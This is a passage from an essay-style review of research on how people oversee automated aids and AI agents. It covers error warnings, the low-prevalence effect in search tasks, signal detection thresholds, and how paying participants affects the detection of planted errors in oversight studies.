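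Demand characteristics could also explain some of the drop from 3.31 to 2.59. Students who had just heard that people rely too much on automated aids, and commit two named errors when they do, knew what the researchers were counting and may have wanted to do well on it. Skitka's design can't rule this out because it had no group that learned the hypothesis without learning how to avoid the errors. The unchanged omission errors are slight evidence against this explanation, because students eager to please would have tried to avoid both kinds of error, although trying may not be enough to catch an unannounced event.

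### An error notice in a hiring task

Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, logged what people checked after reading a notice. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with at most ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and a third had a low one because the system had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could choose quickly from the opening screen, but could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

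The control group read a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, that similar systems sometimes make errors, and that it was therefore essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read that European data protection law restricts purely automated decisions, that they were obliged to verify the ratings and were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. (The researchers never asked them to justify their choices.)

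The table gives averages for some of the main measures. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| Measure | Control | Error notice | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on applicants' chat transcripts, first job | 27 | 36 | 24 |
| Seconds on applicants' chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32* | 18 |
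| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The notice had moderate effects on some measures of checking. It increased the number of detail pages opened for the first job by 0.67 standard deviations, and the time, clicks and page visits devoted to the chat transcripts for the second job by between 0.55 and 0.64. But these four results come from a table of 18 comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The warned participants also spent less time than the control group on the applicants' main pages, 121 seconds against 234 for the first job and 244 against 285 for the second. These times contradict Kupfer and colleagues' summary that warned participants tended to check more on every measure.

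Reminding people of their responsibility had no detectable effect on checking. Participants did take in the reminder, since those who received it agreed more than the control group that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little.

Both notices told people to verify, but only the one that gave them a reason to doubt the ratings clearly increased checking. That fits Skitka's results, where an order worked better with an explanation. However, only the error-notice group learned that artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, which might have made people suspicious. The difference between the two notices, 15.2 detail pages against 10.5, is also small enough to be chance.

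The extra checking didn't lead to better choices. Participants who opened more detail pages generally chose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. But even if that correlation were entirely causal, an increase of 0.67 standard deviations in pages opened would improve choices by only about a third of a standard deviation, or a quarter of one applicant. With around 30 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a gain that small. The control group was also already choosing more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement.

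The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions as better. Two of the four rating questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so the score partly measures how much checking people say they did. People who had read that checking was essential might well report more of it. Researchers who relied on such a questionnaire in an oversight study would find a benefit that doesn't appear in participants' choices.

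### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Participants' experience with a system can counteract a warning that it makes errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check the system. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students, but for the other half it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter gave this second group feedback on the faults they had detected.

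In the test that followed, students who had experienced failures in training requested about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. This difference stayed the same over the first nine faults, all of which the aid announced. When the aid missed the tenth, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of the others. After experiencing that one real failure, they did about as well as the others when the aid missed another fault soon afterwards (22% and 18% failed to notice it in time). Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference on the tenth fault is too large to be likely by chance.

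The students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely for them, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings, and when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from an earlier experiment by their research group, in which the failures during training were wrong diagnoses. Those participants checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only heard a warning, but watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent.

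A related experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) also exposed some participants to failures of the diagnostic aid during training. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept diagnoses without proper verification.

A user whose agent once booked the wrong day might similarly learn to check only dates. If the practice round of an oversight study contains the same type of error as the main task, the detection rate will overstate how well participants catch other types. Experiencing failures also gives participants an idea of how often they happen, which a warning that the aid "may fail" does not. This may partly explain the advantage of experience over warnings.

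### How long the effects last

The best evidence on duration comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students. Some saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start and then give 20 correct ones over four half-hour blocks. Others saw only the 20 correct diagnoses. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly. The effect on checking did not fade in the same way. Across the session, students who had seen the failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest.

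At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These counts include two further groups who had seen only five correct diagnoses before that point. The two students who followed the wrong diagnosis despite an early failure had both seen the long run of 20 correct diagnoses. That might mean the protection was wearing off, but two people are too few to tell.

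Studies have tested written and spoken notices over shorter periods. The notice in the hiring task still had some effect on the second job, which began at most about ten minutes after the first. Kupfer and colleagues recommend that companies regularly remind staff of possible errors, though they tested only a single notice. Repetition alone is probably not enough, because Skitka's "Verify" prompt came with every directive and changed nothing, while an explanation given once before the flights reduced commission errors.

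In ordinary use, months can pass between a warning and an error. A user who read a disclaimer when she installed her agent, and has since seen it make dozens of correct bookings, is in much the same position as Bahner's warned students just before the first missed alarm.

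## How often errors are planted

Suppose an oversight study shows each participant ten museum bookings made by an agent, five of them wrong. Halfway through, a participant will have noticed that the agent fails about half the time, even if told it was reliable. That failure rate is specific to the study, because people would soon stop using an agent that got half their bookings wrong.

Many agent studies plant errors often so that they need fewer trials. If a booking agent fails 2% of the time, researchers need about 1,000 bookings to see how people respond to 20 errors. If it fails half the time, they need about 40. Researchers who study cancer screening and airport security have the same problem, and they have measured how frequent targets affect the people searching for them.

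### Skill and readiness to flag

Some errors leave ambiguous evidence. The museum visitor might notice that the total is $3 higher than she expected, which could be an ordinary booking fee or a sign that the agent chose the wrong type of ticket. Whether she flags the booking depends on how well she can tell fees from errors and on how much suspicion she needs before she speaks up. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, measures these two things separately.

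Flagging a real error is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct acceptance. Signal detection theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. On a suitable scale, correct outputs arouse 0 on average and errors arouse d′ ("d prime"), with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. d′ is the person's sensitivity. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell errors from correct outputs, and a person with a d′ of 4 rarely confuses them. The person flags any output that arouses more suspicion than a threshold, called the criterion.

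With d′ = 2 and a threshold of 1, a person flags 84% of errors and 16% of correct outputs. If she lowers the threshold to 0.5, she flags 93% of errors and 31% of correct outputs. A researcher who recorded only hits would think she had become better at telling errors from correct outputs, even though her d′ is still 2.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. An ideal observer flags an output when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output, where p is the error rate and

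β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If the output is wrong, flagging it gains the value of a hit and avoids the penalty for a miss. If the output is right, flagging it loses the value of a correct acceptance and incurs the penalty for a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice when the gain, weighted by the probability of an error given the evidence, exceeds the loss, weighted by the probability that the output is correct given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two probabilities is p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, and rearranging gives β. On the suspicion scale, the threshold is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

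The table works this out for an observer with d′ = 2 when the two payoff sums are equal.

| Error rate | β | Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.42 | 72% | 8% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 49 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | Almost none |

With the same skill, the same person catches 84% of errors when half the bookings contain one and 17% when 2% do. She catches fewer in the second case because she uses a stricter threshold for stopping a booking, not because she is careless. Among 1,000 bookings with 20 errors, the strict threshold misses about 17 errors and stops two correct bookings. The threshold that suited the 50% study would miss only three errors but stop about 156 correct bookings.

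Payoffs can partly offset this. If the combined payoff for hits and misses is ten times that for correct acceptances and false alarms, β at a 2% error rate drops from 49 to 4.9, and the observer flags 58% of errors and 4% of correct outputs. Overlooking a $500 flight booked for the wrong day may well justify that ratio, but overlooking a $3 overcharge probably doesn't.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

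In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People with no special training looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the lower share of images with a target as 2%. Each image stayed on screen until the person responded, so the misses weren't caused by too little viewing time.

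In a similar experiment, reported in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 people search simulated luggage for guns and knives. They missed 15% of weapons when 6% of bags held one, 6% when half did, and 2% when 94% did. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.6 at both extremes. By the formula, an ideal observer with that sensitivity and equal payoffs would miss about 15%, 4% and 0.5%, so people adjusted their readiness to flag a bag in the right direction, though not quite as far as the ideal observer would. They also put less effort into searching when weapons were rare, taking 1.2 seconds to declare a bag safe at 6% prevalence and 2.7 seconds at 94%.

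Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people set their thresholds 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The threshold shift was larger when the gap between the two target rates was larger, and professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices. The average shift may be too high because small studies reported the most extreme shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

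In the same meta-analysis, telling people after every trial whether they were right enlarged the shift by almost a full standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments, one on road hazards and one on matching faces, in which rarity raised the threshold only when participants learned how they had done. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, discuss a simple sorting task in which the effect reversed and people counted more borderline cases as targets once real ones became rare.

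People who use agents find out about only some of the agents' errors. The museum visitor learns at the door that her booking is for the wrong day, but she may never learn about a $3 overcharge. Her threshold might therefore rise less than it would in a laboratory that corrects her after every booking, so the figures in the table are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

A higher threshold may also not be the main cause of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and their paper's title gives their explanation: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Habit may contribute too, because someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times in a row can press it again before she has taken in what is on the screen. People who approve one agent action after another could do the same.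 If mind wandering and habit cause the misses, raising the stakes of a miss might help less than the formula implies, because the person never weighs the evidence.

### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

People searching for targets in a laboratory have no patients or passengers to protect, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at their real job. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's screening work under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

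The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference small enough to be chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. (The second fact is less impressive than it sounds, because those eight cancers had six chances of discovery in the laboratory and one in the clinic.)

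The clinical readers may have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, as well as stricter about what they flagged. Their sensitivity (d′) was roughly 1.4, compared with about 1.8 in the laboratory. If the laboratory readers had kept their sensitivity and only become strict enough to flag 20% of healthy cases, they would have missed about 17% of cancers, rather than the 30% missed in the clinic. But each clinical rate comes from only 50 readings, too few to establish a difference in sensitivity.

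Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They couldn't raise the clinic's cancer rate to 50% without everyone noticing, and they couldn't ask radiologists to read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on the reading.

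The rise in misses is compatible with a 2003 laboratory experiment that seems to contradict it. David Gur and colleagues found in that experiment that the frequency of disease did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots hits against false alarms for every possible threshold, so the area under it measures readers' skill and would not change if only their threshold moved. Evans and colleagues recount that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with frequency in a way that fits a moving threshold.

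Another result from Gur's group is harder to reconcile. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they or others had already judged in the clinic. The set again had far more abnormal cases than usual. Measured by both hits and false alarms, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. If the same holds for overseeing agents, people may judge their own bookings better than a stranger's.

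Frequent errors and low stakes could have opposite effects on performance in the laboratory. A reader who expects disease in half the cases flags more readily and so misses less, but she may judge less accurately because there is no real patient. Which effect is larger could vary by study. Some comparisons find little difference between laboratory and clinical performance. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, concluded that test sets describe the clinical performance of a group of radiologists reasonably well if the readers also see each patient's earlier images.

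### How participants learn the error rate

Ishibashi and colleagues didn't tell their participants what share of bags held weapons. When asked afterwards, participants estimated 7%, 55% and 92%, and the true rates were 6%, 50% and 94%. They had learned the rates from feedback after each bag on whether they were right, over 300 bags per condition.

Telling people the rate doesn't easily displace what they have learned this way. Lau and Huang (2010), as described by Ishibashi and colleagues, used a coloured background to show participants whether a target was likely (50%) or unlikely (10%). Participants gave up sooner when the colour indicated a low chance, but the share of targets they missed followed the overall rate, not the colour, even when the colour was always accurate.

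In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues varied only what they told experienced radiologists about the number of abnormal images. Twenty-two radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice, 15 of which were abnormal. One group, for example, was told to expect 9 abnormal images in the first reading and 15 in the second. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the study, the researchers found no evidence that these announcements affected the radiologists' skill at interpreting the images. The images themselves may have undercut the false announcements, since radiologists told to expect 9 abnormal images were looking at 15.

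Expectations formed through experience can persist even after people are accurately told what will change. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a burning building. Some trained with an average of six explosive cylinders per mission and others with two. The researchers then told them, accurately, whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Students who moved from many hazards to few still removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom the number of hazards had not changed. Every group missed few explosive cylinders, so the outdated expectation showed up as false alarms.

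An oversight study can create the same problem in its practice round. If half the practice bookings are wrong, participants may still expect frequent errors after being told that errors are now rare. Psychologists have used such rounds deliberately to help people miss fewer rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most remedies for missed rare targets failed in the laboratory, but that a short period of practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help people in a later block with rare targets and no feedback. A researcher who wants to measure ordinary checking but uses an error-filled practice round would be applying this remedy unintentionally.

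It is less clear how quickly people learn how often errors occur. Wolfe and Van Wert varied the frequency of targets gradually and estimated that people judge it over about four dozen trials, whereas Tai and colleagues cite evidence that expectations can form after as few as ten targets. Many oversight studies show each participant fewer than ten tasks. An agent's mistake may be more memorable than a knife in a simulated suitcase, but Beck and colleagues found that three early errors did not change later checking.

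Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, show that ten examples can be enough to affect decisions about generative AI. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool turn ten written prompts into diagrams, failing on one, three or five of them. They guessed each time whether the tool would succeed, and saw a summary of its results at the end. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each correct one. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

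The experiment measured willingness to use the tool. The researchers showed participants which diagrams had failed, so the bids don't measure how well people detect errors, but they do suggest how strongly people update after seeing them. If participants had expected the same success rate as in the demonstrations and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a gap of 20 cents. The actual gap was 6 cents. However, participants also had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

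The falling bids point to another difference between a study with many planted errors and ordinary use. People who think an AI tool fails half the time can stop using it, but participants in an oversight study usually can't. The researchers therefore record how people supervise an agent that many of them would have stopped using at home.

### A single failure

Researchers can keep participants from learning an inflated error rate by giving each participant only one error. Psychologists who study automation have done this, prompted by evidence that people stop watching a machine that works steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, for example, found that when people had other tasks to do as well, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at noticing failures of automation whose reliability stayed constant than failures of automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only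 task, they noticed failures very efficiently with both kinds.

Molloy and Parasuraman then reduced the failures to one per person in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). In a 30-minute session, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. That was true of a simple monitoring task and of a complex one that people did alongside other tasks. When people did only the complex task, the timing made no difference.

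As the session goes on, participants get tired and also see more correct operation, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two lowered detection. The learned error rate probably plays some part, since participants had seen nothing go wrong for 20 minutes before the late failure. Bahner's students were in a similar position, and most of them overlooked the first missed alarm after nine correct ones.

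In agent studies, whether participants have other tasks may matter as much as the number of errors. A participant who only reviews bookings resembles the people who only monitored, and they stayed alert. A user who answers her email while an agent buys tickets is more vulnerable to missing errors. Planting a single error will not make a study realistic if the participant has no other task.

### Why the gap widens as errors become rarer

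Improving an agent lowers the error rate its users encounter but not the rate at which researchers plant errors. If half the cases in a study contain errors, the observer with d′ = 2 detects 84% of them, whether the real agent fails on 10%, 2% or 0.1% of tasks. In real use, her ideal detection rate at those failure rates is 46%, 17% and under 1%, so the study overstates it by a factor of about two, about five and more than a hundred, respectively.

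These figures assume that she looks at the evidence. The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, p × d × (L + B) > c, used a fixed value for d, the chance that checking exposes an error. For ambiguous errors, d depends on p, because someone who expects few errors will explain away the extra $3 as a fee. When the error rate falls from 50% to 2%, p falls by a factor of 25, but p × d falls from 0.42 to 0.0034, a factor of about 120. Expecting few errors therefore gives her less reason to open the trace and makes her less likely to suspect an error if she does. At the 2% rate, if 30% of users looked anyway, out of habit or caution, and then applied the ideal threshold, they would catch about 5% of all errors.

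The overall error rate can also hide how rare a particular mistake is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 were that rare. Players had also had less practice at recognising those items, so expectation may not account for the whole difference. An agent might fail on 3% of bookings but choose the wrong museum branch in only one in a thousand, and users who watch for wrong dates may not think to check the branch. A study that plants the wrong branch in five out of ten bookings teaches participants to look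 for it.

There is little direct evidence at the error rates that good agents may reach. Most of the low-frequency conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%. The gap in detection between common and rare errors also depends on how obvious the error is. If d′ is 4 rather than 2, the ideal observer catches 98% of errors when half the outputs are wrong and still catches 85% when 2% are. Showing "Sunday" in large type beside the payment button could raise d′ in this way for wrong dates, but a $3 discrepancy in the total would remain as ambiguous as before.

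## Paying participants to find errors

Researchers can counteract the effects of rare errors by offering money, but the result depends on what exactly they pay for.

| Scheme | What it rewards | False alarms | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Finishing the task | Cost nothing | Lowers hourly earnings if the fee is per task |
| Pay per detection | Each real error reported | Cost nothing unless the researchers deduct for them | Pays if it exposes more errors |
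| Pay for overall accuracy | Each correct verdict, whether a flag or an acceptance | Cost as much as misses | Pays little when almost every output is correct |
| Prize for the top performers | Beating other participants | Lower the person's rank | Pays only for people who might reach the cut-off |

If researchers pay participants for each error they detect and deduct nothing for false alarms, β in the earlier threshold formula is zero and the ideal observer flags every booking. At $1 per error and an error rate of 2%, she earns an average of 2 cents a booking without opening a trace, and the researchers record a detection rate of 100%. They can prevent this by deducting money for false alarms or by making participants say what is wrong.

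Paying for overall accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it gives participants little reason to check the evidence when errors are rare. Suppose each correct verdict earns $1. When half the bookings are wrong, a participant who accepts them all earns an average of 50 cents per booking, while an ideal observer with d′ = 2 who checks the evidence earns 84 cents. When 2% are wrong, the averages are 98.0 and 98.2 cents. Checking therefore adds 34 cents per booking in the first case and about a fifth of a cent in the second.

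### Rewarding hits when errors are rare

If the researchers pay $1 for each error found and deduct 10 cents for each false alarm, the payoff ratio is ten to one, as in the earlier example. That ratio raised the ideal observer's hit rate from 17% to 58% when 2% of bookings contained errors. In 1,000 bookings with 20 errors, she finds about 12 errors instead of three, but also stops about 36 correct bookings instead of two.

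Paying the participant to find errors leads her to find more of them, but it lowers her overall accuracy from 98.2% to 95.6%, which is worse than if she had accepted everything.

The payment also works only if she is already looking at the evidence. It earns her an average of only 0.8 cents a booking, which isn't enough to get her to open a stranger's trace if that takes 20 cents' worth of effort. To get her to open it, the researchers would have to offer about $25 per error and deduct $2.50 per false alarm. Smaller rewards can therefore affect what people flag without getting them to check.

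People respond to such payoffs. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to detect a familiar object in cluttered scenes. They varied how often the object appeared, and the rewards and penalties for detecting or missing it. People were less likely to detect the object when it was rare, but larger rewards for detecting it made up for this. A model that assumed people maximise their reward predicted the results accurately, and participants learned the best strategy quickly.

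Cancelling the effect of a 2% error rate requires a payoff ratio of 49 to 1 under the threshold formula, and the ideal observer would then stop about 156 correct bookings in every 1,000. That many false alarms might be acceptable in cancer screening, but few people would keep an agent whose work they had to stop that often.

Incentives can also improve skill. In *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues, 2012), people who gained or lost points while learning to spot threats in luggage developed more skill during training than people who trained without incentives.

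The problem with accuracy pay is more general than the example of the $1 verdicts. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a worker who reviews an AI system's output and chooses how much effort e to put in, from 0 to 1. In a simple version, e is also the probability that she catches an error, and the effort costs her e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p, the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e). When each correct output earns R, her expected gain is

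R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

The marginal benefit of effort to the participant is R × p and its marginal cost is e, so her best choice is e = R × p. Keeping her effort at 0.5 takes a payment of 1 when the AI is wrong half the time, 25 when it is wrong 2% of the time and 500 when it is wrong once in a thousand. Yin and colleagues prove that, under any scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the output, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, although well-designed bonus schedules slow the growth.

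Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors by making the AI fail on a random share ρ of tasks, and to pay the worker a bonus b for each of these tasks she gets right. In the simple version, her optimal effort becomes ρ × b, whatever the value of p. With errors planted in 10% of tasks and a bonus of 5, it stays at 0.5 even if the AI is otherwise almost perfect.

An oversight experiment that plants errors and pays a bonus for finding them has the same structure as the method Yin and colleagues propose for making people check. A researcher who uses it to find out whether people check will probably overestimate how much they normally do.

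### A prize for the most accurate

The largest test of a bonus for reviewing AI output found almost no effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online crowdworkers verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error.

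Just before the task, half the participants read that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Participants who read it marked slightly more figures as wrong, including correct ones, but the increase was too small to matter. The experiment was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups, so it would probably have detected a sizeable effect of the bonus.

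Beck and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants may already have been doing their best, since they spent longer on each screen than the researchers expected and some wrote to say they cared about the work. The task may have been too hard for extra effort to help, or the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The prize had an expected value of 7.5 pence for a participant with an average chance of winning, on top of a fee of £1.95 for tables that took about nine minutes. Doubling her chance would have added only another 7.5 pence to that value.

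There is also good evidence that difficulty contributed to missed errors. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus can't give people knowledge they lack, though effort may have made some difference on the other tables. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but participants who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and experimental condition.

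The task also gave participants strong reasons to look for errors without any bonus. Beck and colleagues asked them about correctness on every screen, and four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained an error. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same £0.75 would change the behaviour of someone who hadn't been thinking about errors. The prize also rewarded overall accuracy, so flagging indiscriminately would have hurt a participant's chances of winning it. Paying for each error detected could have a quite different effect.

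Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. People may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or they may have judged each table afresh. Participants who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, which supports the first explanation.

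The researchers also required half the participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, missing more errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis.

Having to type a correction with every flag made people flag less. A user who rejects an agent's booking may have to make the booking herself, which is more work than typing a correction. A study in which participants only have to click a "Report a problem" button leaves out this extra work.

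The journal version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same 2,784 participants and again finds no meaningful effect of the bonus or the early errors.

### When money buys effort

Larger and more certain payments have worked better. In the fourth maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher pay reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong answers by 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46).

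Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, which made mistakes easier to spot. The highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 2.47 on the same scale, far more than multiplying the pay by 50 did.

Participants were paid for correct answers, so rejecting the AI's answer earned them nothing unless they found the right exit. They therefore had no financial reason to flag answers indiscriminately. But each participant experienced both pay levels, and the contrast may have made the money more noticeable than a single rate would have.

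The closest evidence on paying per detection comes from a proofreading study. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling errors in articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to find them. Participants had to enter each misspelled word, its line number and the correct spelling. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Those offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than people offered no bonus.

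Another group received the extra dollar however many errors they found, and they also found 1.3 more. In a further experiment, it made no difference whether people learned of the money before or after accepting the job, which suggests that they weren't working harder out of gratitude for an unexpected dollar. Ho and colleagues think workers treat even flat pay as conditional, because a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work and withhold the fee. On this account, workers try harder when more money is at risk.

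When the researchers guaranteed the basic fee to anyone who found at least one error, participants with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Removing the fear of rejection changed performance by about as much as tripling the pay. A flat fee is not a neutral baseline for an online oversight study if participants believe they could lose it by missing errors.

Ho and colleagues tried bonuses on four tasks and concluded that bonuses help only when extra effort produces better work. They suggest testing for this by checking whether people who spend longer on the task do better. They also found that small bonuses had little or no effect, which could explain why Shaw and colleagues saw little improvement in an earlier study that offered a three-cent bonus on top of 30 cents.

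A large bonus can lead participants to spend more time on a task without making them more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI fact-checker. Participants in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right.

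The bonus slowed people down in every group, but overall accuracy hardly changed on the sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% among people working alone, and from 73.3% to 72.4% among people who saw the fact-checker's search results and evidence. Neither change was statistically significant.

The exception was the set of sentences that the fact-checker had judged wrongly. People working alone got 61.4% of these right without the bonus and 67.1% with it, a difference just inside the usual limit of significance. The bonus didn't help people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, and they continued to follow its mistakes. (The assisted groups with a bonus took part a week after those without one, which makes that comparison less secure.)

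Much of the contrast with the maze experiment probably arises because a maze contains everything needed to prove an answer wrong, while a reader of a disputed claim may search for another ten minutes and still be unsure. Jain and colleagues had also urged all participants to put quality before quantity and warned the assisted groups about mistakes, so the bonus could do less to make participants more careful.

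### Paying for the act of checking

Researchers can also pay people to do the work themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding visible verification leads more workers to verify and reduces the harm from excessive delegation. But people can go through the visible steps of verification without doing the thinking those steps are supposed to involve.

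Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a payment of this kind with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept an AI's suggestion or classify it themselves. One group earned six pence per correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third earned three pence, plus six more if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

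The first group accepted the AI's suggestion 51% of the time, the second 13% and the third 20%. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as highly significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would not distinguish them from chance, whereas the fall in acceptance is far too large to attribute to chance.

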